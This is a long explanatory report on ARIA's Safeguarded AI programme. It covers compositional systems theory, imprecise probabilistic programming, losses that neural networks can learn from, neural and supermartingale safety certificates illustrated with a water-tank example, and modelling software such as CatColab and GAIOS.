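Engineers also need to compare models. One model might record the tank's level in millimetres, while the model used in the proof has 11 whole-number levels. If the simple model faithfully represents the detailed one, a safety proof about the simple model should also apply to the detailed one.

The mathematical structure for this is a double category, which has two kinds of arrow and squares that connect them. Corfield's *Category-theoretic systems theory* (2025) gives the example of sets, with functions as one kind of arrow and relations as the other. In this example, a square holds if the functions on its sides send every pair in the top relation to a pair in the bottom one. In Libkind and Myers's theory, one kind of arrow joins systems together and the other maps one system to another. The squares show when simplifying the parts also gives a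 valid simplification of the whole.

Some earlier theories described connections well but had no maps between systems, or allowed maps only between systems with identical interfaces. Others had more general maps but assumed that every interface divides into inputs and outputs. The interfaces of physical systems often don't divide that way. For example, two connected pipes share a pressure, and neither pipe's pressure is the input to the other.

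Libkind and Myers construct theories for systems that feed outputs into inputs, systems that share variables, and systems that, like Petri nets, join by gluing parts of their diagrams together. These theories follow the same rules, but they don't fully meet the call, which asked for a way to combine different kinds of model in one system. To connect a Petri net to a differential equation, a user still has to translate both into a theory that contains them.

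Treating maps as a basic ingredient has an unexpected benefit, because a system's history is also a map. For example, one system might be a clock that only counts, and another a tank of water. A map from the clock to the tank assigns a water level to every tick in a way that respects the tank's rules, which is exactly a possible history of the tank. This fails if the tank's level changes randomly, because a counting clock can follow only updates whose result is certain. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem with a clock that also produces a growing stream of random seeds, so that the level at each tick depends on the seeds so far. Defining histories this way makes it much easier to prove how the behaviour of a whole system relates to that of its parts. Lynch, Myers and their colleagues came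 from three of ARIA's theory projects, so the collaboration that Dalrymple wanted did happen, at least in this case.

### Working with unknown probabilities

Imprecise probability represents an unknown chance, such as the tank's chance of a rise, with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In his call, Dalrymple suggested credal sets as a starting point, which are sets that contain every weighted average of their members. For one step of the tank, the credal set contains every distribution in which the chance of a rise is between 0.25 and 0.4. A safety requirement has to hold for the worst of these distributions.

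Such sets are awkward to compose. For example, one line of a program might toss a fair coin, another pick heads or tails in some unknown way, and a third check whether they match. The probability of a match is exactly one half if the pick comes first, but if the toss comes first, the standard mathematics allows the pick to depend on it, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Because the result depends on the order of two lines that don't refer to each other, it is risky to rearrange programs or build them from separate parts.

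Liell-Cock and Staton's *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024) removes the problem by naming each unknown choice. A program then amounts to a table with one ordinary probability distribution for each setting of the named unknowns, and the order of independent lines no longer matters. Taking all the distributions in the table and their averages gives back a credal set.

Modellers who name unknowns must also decide which ones are the same. Suppose an unknown called *a* determines whether the tank's chance of a rise is 0.25 or 0.4. If two successive steps both use *a*, the probability of a rise followed by a fall is between 0.1875 and 0.24. If the second step uses a separate unknown *b*, the range widens to 0.15 to 0.30. A shared name suits a valve with a permanent fault, while separate names suit a valve that can stick and then free itself. The choice doesn't affect the worst case for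 overflow, which is a 0.4 chance of a rise at every step either way.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the idea into IMP, a small language inside the programming language Haskell. Many existing tools convert a random program into a decision diagram that branches on the result of each coin toss, then multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that lead to the event of interest. IMP does the same, but when the probability of a toss is unknown, it keeps a variable in place of a number. The resulting diagram can give exact answers, upper and lower bounds, or the gradients that machine learning needs. Haskell's type checker enforces the rules for combining unknowns before the program runs. Because a decision diagram branches on a finite number of tosses, the approach suits a tank that runs for 50 steps better than one that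 may run indefinitely.

IMP can therefore express the uncertainty about the valve, and the double operadic theory can connect the tank to the rest of the plant, but in early 2026 nobody had combined the two. Lynch and colleagues explain that the usual mathematics of sets of distributions lacks a property their construction needs, and they hope to use the version with named unknowns in future work. They also say the foundations for random systems in continuous time are not yet in place. A power grid with fluctuating wind generation would need both.

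### Requirements that a neural network can learn from

In ordinary logic a requirement is either true or false, which is little help in training a neural network. Training makes many small adjustments, each meant to reduce a number called the loss, so it needs a measure of how far the network is from meeting the requirement. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey lead a project on quantitative predicate logic, in which formulas have numerical values. They want one framework that connects requirements for a machine-learning component with requirements for the physical system around it, according to ARIA's project descriptions.

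Suppose a network controls the tank's drain and must open it at least 90% when the level is 9. If the network opens it only 50%, a natural choice of loss is 0.4. Now add another requirement with a loss of 0.1. If "and" means the larger of the two losses, the total is 0.4, and training acts only on the larger loss until the two are equal. If "and" means the sum, the total is 0.5 and training acts on both at once. But "A and A" then has twice the loss of "A", although the two mean the same in ordinary logic.

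Linear logic, which tracks how many times an argument uses each assumption, already has two kinds of "and" that fit these readings. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) applies a numerical form of this logic to training and checking neural networks. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) belongs to the same line of work.

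Requirements that begin with "for every" are harder to express as a loss. If the drain rule applies to every level between 8 and 10, the loss could be the worst value in that range. It reaches zero only if the network obeys the rule everywhere, but each adjustment to the network responds only to the worst case. An average responds to all levels, but it can be small even when the network breaks the rule dangerously at one of them. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as a fundamental problem for the field, because many requirements in machine learning contain "for every" or "there exists" while most results cover only simpler formulas. Extending a logic to cover such requirements often means giving up either completeness, so that some valid statements have no proof, or continuity, so that a tiny change in the network can make the loss jump.

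A mistake in translating a requirement into a loss function could train a network to be unsafe even as its loss fell to zero. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, therefore formalise differentiable logics so that a computer can check proofs about them. They also formalise the supporting mathematics, including L'Hôpital's rule. The long-term goal is a translator that is proved correct, like the CompCert compiler, but produces loss functions instead of machine code. Even a perfect translator would only help the network learn the requirement, and someone would still have to prove that the trained network meets it.

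### What existed by December 2026

ARIA changed the plan before the first results could be combined. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, reports that Dalrymple released all but a few theory teams from the main project in autumn 2025. Myers had been expected to integrate all their formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. The project would concentrate instead on software for programming with category theory, on the double operadic theory, and on example applications. Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole system by September 2026. Baez was reporting from outside the programme and warned that he might have some details wrong.

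No public copy of the thesis seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and ARIA's programme page still describes a dissertation-length definition as the intended output. The work was unfinished shortly before the deadline, since *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, was still reworking the foundations in July. The part of the theory for stating requirements was at an earlier stage. Nachmany (2026), in *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, a talk at the Topos Institute on 27 August, showed how to attach a logic to the theory so that people can write statements about systems inside it, for example that some state stays the same when a given input arrives.

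Nachmany's construction covers regular logic, which has "and" and "there exists" but not "or", "not" or "for every". A colleague was working on stronger logics. Nachmany also listed worked examples for particular machines and a full written explanation as next steps. The requirement for the tank needs "for every" and a numerical limit on a probability, so a complete language for such requirements was probably still some time away.

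The programme page lists 7 of the 22 theory projects as closed and 15 as active, but these labels are weak evidence of whether a project succeeded. ARIA planned from the start to fund the first projects only until September 2025 and then choose again. Jade Master's project on a programming language for category theory has closed, for example, but Baez lists Master among the people building the example applications. An active project may no longer contribute to the common language. The call allowed teams to change direction, and Alex Kavvos's project now has a different title from the one in ARIA's original descriptions.

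The strand's clear results are mostly mathematics, with some software. The papers contain proofs that other researchers can build on, IMP provides a method that programmers can try, and the Topos Institute makes some of the ideas available to users through CatColab, its category-based modelling software. Most of the published work shows that a construction is mathematically sound, but not that an engineer can use it to model a real plant faster or more accurately than with existing tools.

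### The comparison with SQL

Dalrymple in 2024 and Ammann in 2026 both compared their best case to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, and to SQL, the database language based on it. Codd's model organised data into tables and defined a small set of operations on them. Users could describe the data they wanted and leave the computer to work out how to find it.

The comparison with SQL is apt in one technical respect, because connecting systems in the double operadic theory produces another system, just as every operation on tables produces another table. This property lets people build complicated queries from simple ones. A language can also rest on abstract mathematics that most of its users never learn, as SQL does.

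Likely demand is a weaker point. Businesses in 1970 already kept large volumes of records and needed to search them, but few organisations today write formal models with explicit uncertainty, and those that do have specialised tools and colleagues who know them. David Michael Roberts, a pure mathematician who says he hopes applied category theory succeeds, argued on the Category Theory Zulip (2025), a discussion forum, that the subject will either help people with no interest in category theory solve their own problems or remain an intellectual curiosity. There is some evidence for the better outcome, since Baez's team uses his related mathematics to build software for modelling epidemics. But that team includes the mathematician who developed the theory, and it works on one field at a time.

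Ammann answers that the heaviest users will be AI agents, for which an unfamiliar notation is no obstacle. This is the best argument for expecting the new language to fare differently from earlier general-purpose ones, but people still have to read the models and requirements, and ARIA has cancelled the strand that was to train AI models to be fluent in the language. General-purpose AI systems have improved so much since 2024 that they may be able to learn it from its documentation, but ARIA would have to publish that documentation first.

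Some of the narrower results don't depend on any of this. A Haskell programmer can use IMP without adopting a theory of systems, and a machine-learning team can train a network on a better loss function while keeping all its other tools. These results are less ambitious than a successor to SQL but much easier to adopt.

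## 2020 to 2026: certificates for control systems and neural networks

Control engineers used certificates long before anyone proposed a common modelling language. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the best-known method in 1892, but for a complicated system, finding the function it requires usually took an expert and some luck. Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to propose certificates and used exact solvers to check them. ARIA has funded some of the later work. These methods produce proofs, but mostly for small systems. Their clearest practical success so far is in checking hardware designs.

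### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Suppose the equation ẋ = f(x) describes how a system's state x changes over time, and the system should settle at a resting point x₀. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, give the conditions:

- V(x₀) = 0
- for every other state x in the region of interest, V(x) > 0
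- for the same states, V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system runs. V behaves like energy that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and always drains away. If a tank loses water at a rate equal to its level x, then ẋ = −x, and V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because V̇(x) = −2x². The engineer doesn't have to solve the equation of motion, which may have no solution that anyone can write down. The method can also show where the system can't go. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) explains that if V never increases and starts below some value, it stays below that value.

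Safety often requires less than settling down. A system may wander as long as it never leaves a safe set of states, which *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (2025) gives as the purpose of barrier functions. In one common form, a barrier function B meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The system can become unsafe only by crossing the boundary B = 0 from below, which is impossible because B is always falling there. If up to 2 units of water a minute now flow into the draining tank, ẋ is at most 2 − x. The function B(x) = x − 9 then proves that a level starting at 9 or below never exceeds 9, because at level 9 the water falls by at least 7 units a minute.

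### Supermartingales and the water tank

Neither kind of function suits a tank whose level moves at random, because the level sometimes rises and a long run of bad luck is always possible. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never greater than its present value, like the money of a gambler whose game is fair or worse. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, start from a known rule. Let I be the set of acceptable states and let V be a function that is never negative. If

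- for every x in I, the expected value of V after one step from x is at most V(x), and
- for every x outside I, V(x) ≥ 1,

then a system that starts at x₀ leaves I with probability at most V(x₀).

The average of V over all possible runs can't rise above its starting value, V(x₀), and each run that has left I counts as at least 1 in that average. The proportion of such runs therefore can't exceed V(x₀).

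The water tank's level starts at 2 and rises with probability 0.25 at each step, until it reaches 0 or 10. Take V(x) = 3^(x−10). At overflow, V(10) = 1, as the rule requires. For levels from 1 to 9, the expected next value is

0.25 × 3^(x−9) + 0.75 × 3^(x−11) = (0.75 + 0.25) × 3^(x−10) = V(x).

The expected next value of V equals its present value, so the chance of overflow, across all possible histories of the tank, is at most V(2) = 3^(−8), or about 0.00015. This is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

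The condition at level 0 holds only because the run ends there. If the tank kept running after it emptied, V could rise from level 0 but not fall, and the certificate would fail, as it should, because such a tank is certain to overflow eventually.

The worn valve increases the chance of a rise to 0.4, so the same algebra applies with 1.5 in place of 3. The bound becomes 1.5^(−8), or about 0.039, which is 256 times the bound proved from the wrong model.

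| Chance of a rise | Function | Bound on overflow | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3^(x−10) | 1 in 6,561 | 1 in 7,381 |
| 0.3 | (7/3)^(x−10) | 1 in 879 | 1 in 1,076 |
| 0.4 | 1.5^(x−10) | 1 in 26 | 1 in 45 |

If the chance of a rise is 0.3, the tank meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the simple function can't prove it. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. With r = 7/3, the function V(x) = (r^x − 1)/(r^10 − 1) gives the exact figure of 1 in 1,076, which proves that the tank meets the limit. V increases with the level, so a lower chance of a rise can only reduce its expected value. The same certificate therefore works for any chance of a rise up to 0.3, including the whole range from 0.2 to 0.3.

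### Networks that propose and solvers that check

Guessing 3^(x−10) is easy for anyone who has seen the trick, but few real systems are so tidy. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues automated the search for Lyapunov functions with a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The engineer supplies the system's equations, a region of interest and the size of a neural network, which will serve as V.
2. The learner picks random points in the region and trains the network until the Lyapunov conditions hold at all of them.
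3. The verifier, a solver that reasons exactly about formulas, searches the whole region for a point where a condition fails.
4. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it to the training points, with 20 random points near it, and trains again.
5. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the network is a valid Lyapunov function.

The guarantee comes entirely from the solver. The network, which is not the controller here, only supplies a flexible formula for V so that the user doesn't have to guess the formula's shape.

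The worked example uses the equations ẋ = −x + xy and ẏ = −y, and the region is a circle of radius 100. This system always settles at the origin, but no polynomial Lyapunov function works over the entire plane. The network has two hidden neurons, each squaring a weighted sum of x and y. In each of the first two attempts, the solver found a point that broke the conditions. It found none in the third, which completed the proof.

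Abate and colleagues tested the method on four systems with two or three variables. It took between 0.29 and 33 seconds and covered regions with a radius of 100 to 1,000. Two earlier methods that also learned from counterexamples succeeded only up to a radius of 1. SOSTOOLS, a standard numerical package, was quick and covered a wider region than the new method in one case. But it does not prove its answers correct, and when the researchers checked them with the exact solver, the solver ran out of time on two of the four systems.

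On the worked example, networks with one hidden layer usually succeeded within the limits for regions of radius 200 or more, but none with two hidden layers did. The researchers can't guarantee that the loop ends, and they warn that the verifier is sensitive to the number of variables. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) used the same kind of loop for barrier functions, including for systems that switch between modes.

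### Controllers for random systems

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues extended the approach to random systems and trained the controller together with its certificate. The controller must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. The certificate is a function V that is never negative, at most 1 at the start and at least λ in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the target or V exceeds λ, V's expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step. These conditions guarantee success with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

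A follow-up, *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), raised this guarantee. V can rise by only a limited amount in one step, so the system needs at least N steps to reach an unsafe state. If the expected value of V shrinks by a factor γ at each step, the probability of failure is at most γ^N/λ. With λ = 100 and figures typical of the paper's experiment, the guaranteed chance of success increases from 99% to about 99.87%.

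The experiment produced much weaker guarantees. An agent had to cross a square divided into nine rooms, from one corner to the opposite one, while random noise disturbed each move. The state had only two variables, the agent's coordinates. A controller trained on the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the method could not certify it. The researchers then split the journey into shorter trips between rooms and allowed four hours for each. The certified trips had guarantees between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete route used three trips, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%.

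None of the plotted runs along that route hit a wall, so the true chance of success was probably much higher than 33%. Still, a guarantee that allows a robot to fail two times in three is little help in deciding whether to deploy it in a warehouse. The experiment shows that dividing a task can make a proof possible where the direct method fails, but the guarantee weakens with every part that has to succeed.

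### Neural certificates for hardware

Digital circuits suit this approach better. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which ARIA partly funded, applied it to circuit designs written in the SystemVerilog language. Model checking determines whether every possible execution of a design meets a requirement. The requirements here were written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

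One example is a controller for a buffer that fills from 0 to 7 packets, empties again and repeats. The requirement is that it becomes full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. The method translates the opposite of this requirement into a small automaton, which watches the circuit for a violation. Certain of the automaton's states are marked, and an execution breaks the requirement only if the automaton passes through marked states forever. The certificate is a ranking function V with two conditions:

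- V never increases from one clock cycle to the next
- V decreases whenever the automaton leaves a marked state

The circuit has finitely many states, so V can't decrease forever, and no execution can break the requirement. For example, while the automaton waits for the buffer to fill, V can fall from 8 to 1 as the number of packets rises from 0 to 7.

The researchers trained a network with hidden layers of only eight and five neurons on random executions, converted its weights to integers and gave it to a solver. They compared the method with four existing tools on 194 tasks, which they had made by varying the size of ten standard designs, and allowed five hours for each task. One of the two commercial tools solved nothing. The others did as follows:

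| Method | 7-Seg, Delay and Gray (95 tasks) | Other seven designs (99 tasks) | All 194 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 95 | 85 | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 59 | 97 | 156 |
| nuXmv (academic) | 58 | 59 | 117 |
| ABC (academic) | 27 | 30 | 57 |

The neural method did better than the commercial tool overall, but only because of three of the ten designs. The commercial tool did at least as well on each of the other seven. It solved all ten versions of a video controller, while the neural method failed on all ten because training got stuck before the network met the conditions. On another design, the neural method took minutes, while the existing tools finished in under a second.

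A company would therefore do best to run both kinds of tool. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to other designs, but a simple prototype solved 24 more tasks than a mature commercial product. This is stronger evidence than the nine-room experiment because it includes a comparison with the industry's own tools.

Checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks, and when the certificate is a neural network, the check can take hours.

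### Requirements about the long run

A bound on overflow covers only one kind of requirement. An operator may also want to know the probability that a tank always returns to its normal level after a flood. Giacobbe leads a project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic in ARIA's theory strand, and ARIA's programme page lists it as active. Abate and colleagues, who include Giacobbe, showed how to bound the probability of any requirement in linear temporal logic. Their method splits the proof in two:

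1. Find a region I and a function V₀ that limits the chance of ever leaving the region, by the same rule as for the tank.
2. Find further functions which show that a system that stays in the region meets the requirement with probability 1.

The requirement then holds with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀). Repeating the procedure for the opposite requirement gives an upper bound. In one example, a gambler starts with 50 coins and at each step wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The requirement is that the total eventually stays at 100 or more and does not fall below 10 before then. The certificates show that the probability is between 0.80 and 0.81. Simulating a million games would give a similar figure, but a finite simulation cannot show that the total stays at 100 or more forever.

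A month later, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues published a different certificate for the same class of requirements in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025). Both groups called their certificate the first of its kind. Both methods use a polynomial instead of a neural network. A solver finds the polynomial's coefficients and can search for a controller at the same time. A higher-degree polynomial can give tighter bounds but takes longer to find. The published examples are mostly random walks with one variable, so these papers have widened the range of requirements much more than the range of systems.

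ARIA's 2026 plan still includes finding proof certificates for more types of system among the theory strand's main questions.

### Why the number of variables matters

Much of the work on neural certificates since 2020 has been on checking them faster. A common method is branch and bound. The verifier divides the region into boxes and calculates bounds on the certificate's value and rate of change over each box. If the bounds show that the conditions hold throughout a box, the verifier moves on to the next one. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box and checks the smaller boxes.

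*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) improves both parts of this method. It uses the network's curvature to get tighter limits, so fewer boxes need splitting, and it checks many boxes at once on a graphics processor. It reports much shorter checking times than earlier methods and includes tests on six systems. Its certificates also hold under any disturbance up to a stated size, so the proof can tolerate modest errors in the model.

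Other researchers are adapting existing tools for checking neural networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies one such technique to barrier functions, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using a well-known verifier in control. Engineers who want to try neural certificates should therefore no longer need to write their own checker.

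If a verifier divides each variable's range into 20 pieces, a system with two variables needs 400 boxes, one with six needs 64 million and one with ten needs about 10 trillion. Tighter limits allow larger boxes, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* says checking can eventually become intractable for this reason, and suggests exploiting the structure of systems made of separate parts.

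### Building one certificate from several

Capucci and Myers supply some of the mathematics for that suggestion. When differential equations describe the parts, each part's assumptions and guarantees become conditions on its own Lyapunov function. A part that receives an input a needs a function V that satisfies

V̇ ≤ α(a) − κ(V).

Here κ(V) measures how quickly the part settles when left alone, and α(a) limits how much the input can disturb it. Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability, which means that a small input can push the part only a little way from its resting point.

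Two draining tanks show how the certificates combine. The upper tank receives an inflow a and drains into the lower one, and each loses water at a rate equal to its level. The equations are ẋ₁ = a − x₁ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂. Using the levels themselves as certificates and adding them together gives

V = x₁ + x₂, so V̇ = a − x₂.

This is not enough. If the lower tank is empty and nothing flows in, V stays the same however full the upper tank is, because the water that leaves one tank enters the other. Counting the upper tank's water twice solves the problem:

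V = 2x₁ + x₂, so V̇ = 2a − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2a − V/2.

Now the upper tank's certificate falls by twice as much as the lower tank's rises, and V proves that the whole system settles. Capucci and Myers use the term "slack" for the amount that a connection uses up. To combine certificates, an engineer checks that each part settles quickly enough to cover what it adds to the others, and sums the slack over all the connections. If a pump returned everything from the lower tank to the upper one, no weighting would pass this check, because the water would never leave.

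The combined bound is loose. With a steady inflow of 1, it shows that V eventually settles at 4 or below, whereas both levels settle at 1, where V is 3. But the engineer can search for each tank's certificate separately, which keeps the number of variables in each search small.

Engineers still have to find a certificate for each part and choose the weights, and the theorem doesn't help when the parts interact too strongly. Capucci and Myers hope to extend the method to supermartingales, which would let engineers combine certificates for parts that behave randomly, such as the tank with the unreliable valve.

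### Using certificates without a gatekeeper

In control engineering, the methods are ready for small systems with good models. An engineer designing a controller for a motor or a single tank often already has the equations and can try to certify the design before building it. The certificate is useful whether a person, a standard formula or a neural network produced the controller. A power grid has far too many variables for the experiments above to show whether the methods would work on it, and certificates for its parts would be only as reliable as the model of how those parts interact.

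Hardware checking is the strongest case. A chip's design file already describes its logic exactly, whereas in other applications someone has to write a model of the physical world. Manufacturing errors are still possible, but nobody has to estimate a probability like the valve's chance of sticking. The industry also needs the tools. Giacobbe and colleagues cite figures showing that the median custom-chip project spends 60% of its time on verification. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Amazon Web Services, which suggests commercial interest but isn't evidence that any company has adopted the method.

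Certificates could also help monitor systems while they run, though none of the experiments described here tested this. The tank's certificate limits the risk of overflow at every level, not only at the start. At level 6, for example, the chance of overflow is at most 3^(−4), or about 1.2%. An operator could open an emergency drain whenever this limit exceeds 1%. The calculation takes almost no time, and it works with any controller that the model describes.

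A monitor of this kind has the same weakness as the original proof. If the valve is worn and the true chance of a rise is 0.4, the limit at level 6 is nearly 20%, but the monitor still shows 1.2%. The monitor therefore needs to check the model as well. Over 100 steps, the level should rise about 25 times if the valve is sound and about 40 times if it is worn, so counting the rises would usually reveal the fault. But the tank might overflow before the monitor had recorded enough steps, so the operator would still need an overflow pipe or other protection that doesn't rely on the model.

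## 2025 and 2026: modelling software and the first trials in industry

Few engineers at a power company or a hospital will learn category theory to model their systems. ARIA's platform strand was meant to give them software that hides the mathematics, and its applications strand to find organisations with problems worth modelling. Several of the modelling tools now work. In May 2026 the proof-checking system behind them still existed only as design goals, and the published accounts of the best-documented industrial project contain no measured results.

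### An epidemic model in CatColab

CatColab, the Topos Institute's modelling software, runs in a web browser and looks like a notebook in which text alternates with pieces of a model. According to the institute's overview, *CatColab*, a user first chooses a "logic", which determines what a model can contain. The options include logics for database designs and gene networks.

The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) gives a small epidemic model as an example. It is a Petri net, which describes items moving through a process. The user draws three groups of people (susceptible, infected and recovered) and two events. Infection takes one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. Recovery takes an infected person and returns a recovered one. CatColab stores the drawing as a mathematical object, separate from any results, so one drawing supports several analyses.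 The Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced three for Petri nets:

- a simulation with differential equations, which treats each group as a continuous quantity
- a random simulation, which follows individuals
- a check of whether the model can reach certain states from a given start

The two simulations can disagree. Suppose that each infected person at first infects two others, on average, before recovering. The equations then always produce an epidemic, but in a random simulation of a large population, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out about half the time, because the first few people infected may recover before they infect anyone. A health official responding to a single case needs the random version. The third analysis doesn't need any rates. It can confirm, for example, that nobody in this model ever falls ill if nobody is infected at the start. If travellers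 can bring the disease in, that is a serious omission from the model.

To add vaccination, the user imports the finished model into a new one and attaches an event that moves people from the susceptible group to a new vaccinated group. CatColab then displays the equations that the drawing implies. If S, I, R and V are the sizes of the groups, and β, γ and ν set the rates of infection, recovery and vaccination, they are:

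- dS/dt = −βSI − νS
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI
- dV/dt = νS

Some assumptions are easier to notice in the equations than in the drawing. The term νS means that fewer people get vaccinated each day as the susceptible group shrinks, so a clinic with a fixed daily supply of doses would need a different model. V is also missing from the infection term, which amounts to assuming that the vaccine perfectly protects everyone who gets it.

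Importing a model also lets people build from standard parts. Topos's example for version 0.4 uses one predator–prey model twice, for foxes and rabbits and then for rabbits and grass. Like the theory behind it, the software can't yet combine models from different logics, though Topos lists this as a feature of future versions.

### An AI system that guesses the rules in a data set

CatColab also handles data. Ink & Switch's *Changing the frame*, which the Topos Institute lists among its posts for September 2026, shows this with a public sample of US flight itineraries. The data come in three tables: tickets, directions of travel within a ticket, and individual flights. Each flight links to a direction and a ticket, and each direction links to a ticket.

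The user first asks a language model to import the tables with only these links and to treat everything else as plain text. A type checker, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then confirms that every link leads to a real row. Next, the user and the language model propose stricter rules. One is that a flight's ticket must be the same as the ticket of its direction of travel. If every row obeys this rule, the flight table's ticket column is redundant, so the user can delete it and let the software work out the ticket when needed. Many, but not all, of the language model's suggestions passed the check.

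As with neural certificates, an unreliable system makes proposals and a reliable one checks them. The benefit is cleaner data instead of a safety proof. But the check shows only that the existing rows obey a rule. Next quarter's data could break the rule for a legitimate reason, and someone who knows the airline industry would have to decide whether the rule or the data was wrong.

### CatColab's releases and users

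The Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first test version in October 2024. Carlson (2025), in *CatColab 0.2*, said the next version was ready for scientists to explore and promised that saved models would carry over to later versions. The Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) advertised the organisation's first two full-time software engineering jobs that May. CatColab 0.5, which can turn a database design into SQL code, followed in March 2026, and version 0.6 in June.

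ARIA supports CatColab through Safeguarded AI and separately funds Topos's UK arm in the theory strand. The announcements of versions 0.4 and 0.5 don't include user numbers. In January 2026, Topos wrote that the software was far enough along to start serious conversations with experts in other fields, and mentioned a planned workshop on global health. This suggests that CatColab had few regular users outside the project at the time.

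### What the platform strand is building

Dalrymple's call of February 2025 offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams. Some would build a back end to store models and check proofs, and others would build user interfaces. The call required the back end to accept many kinds of evidence, including Lean proofs, neural barrier certificates and the records that branch-and-bound solvers produce. ARIA would decide after 12 months whether each team should continue. It planned to judge the interface teams by reviews from other teams in the programme. Those reviewers know the work well, but ARIA pays them, so their approval wouldn't show that anyone outside the programme wants the software. ARIA later decided to move the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into the theory and platform work.

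Ink & Switch, an independent research lab, joined the programme in 2025. Its *ARIA Safeguarded AI Programme, new faces* names three partners in its part of the programme: the Topos Institute, the start-up HASH, and a University of Michigan lab that develops the programming environment Hazel. HASH leads the work on interfaces.

Ink & Switch contributes GAIOS, a common base on which the other teams can run their tools and share documents with a full version history. It grew out of Patchwork, software that the lab's staff use every day. The lab's *Introducing GAIOS* described a first version of its access control in November 2025. The lab had yet to add encryption between users and was replacing a synchronisation method that sometimes failed under heavy load.

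The back end is more ambitious. Ammann argues that existing proof software suits people, who work slowly and one file at a time, and that large numbers of AI agents need something different. Her 2026 plan lists the main features she wants:

- The database stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, so an agent can look up or change one part of a large model directly.
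- It can refuse a change that arrives without a valid proof, and adding a fact doesn't mean checking everything again.
- Each agent works on its own copy and shares its changes later, so no agent has to wait for another.
- When two agents' changes conflict, the software names the requirement they break together.

The two connected tanks show why the last feature matters. The upper tank releases at most 2 units of water a step, and the lower one can safely receive 3. Suppose one agent raises the upper tank's release to 3 units. In another copy, a second agent fits a smaller drain to the lower tank, which can now receive only 2. Each change is safe by itself, and each agent can prove it. Ordinary version control would probably merge them, because they alter different lines of the file, but in the merged design the lower tank can overflow. Ammann's system would have to check the connection again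 when it combined the copies, and would then report that the upper tank can release more water than the lower one can safely receive.

As this example also shows, agents can work without waiting only because nobody checks their changes against each other until later. If thousands of agents change closely connected parts, many of their proofs may no longer apply after a merge. Dividing a model into parts with narrow interfaces should reduce this problem, which is one reason the platform depends on the theory strand.

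Ammann wants interfaces that show specification reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the water tank example, such an interface might flag that the proof assumes a 0.25 chance of a rise and request a source for that figure. Other interfaces would help groups agree on requirements, or warn operators when new measurements no longer fit the model.

Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, wrote in May 2026 that ARIA's list closely matches tools the company has spent years building. These include a database that records where each fact came from and when it was true, and Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. But he describes proofs of safety, the hardest part of ARIA's list, as something HASH hopes to add to its platform.

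| Product | What worked, and when | Planned or unfinished at that time |
|---|---|---|
| CatColab | Drawing, simulating and reusing models; displaying equations (March 2026) | Combining models from different logics |
| GAIOS | Basic access control for shared documents (November 2025) | Encryption between users; more reliable synchronisation |
| HASH's tools | Petri-net editor and simulator; database with history (May 2026) | Proofs of safety |
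| Proof-checking back end | Design goals only (May 2026) | Structured storage; changes that require proofs; fast parallel checking |

### Nine application teams

ARIA gave nine teams a total of £5.4 million in the first phase of the applications strand. They worked on energy, transport, telecommunications, clinical trials and supply chains. In its notice to bidders, ARIA described this phase as a way to understand customers' needs, and suggested that teams find data sets and design tests for AI controllers. Between two and four teams would then receive much more money to apply the programme's tools.

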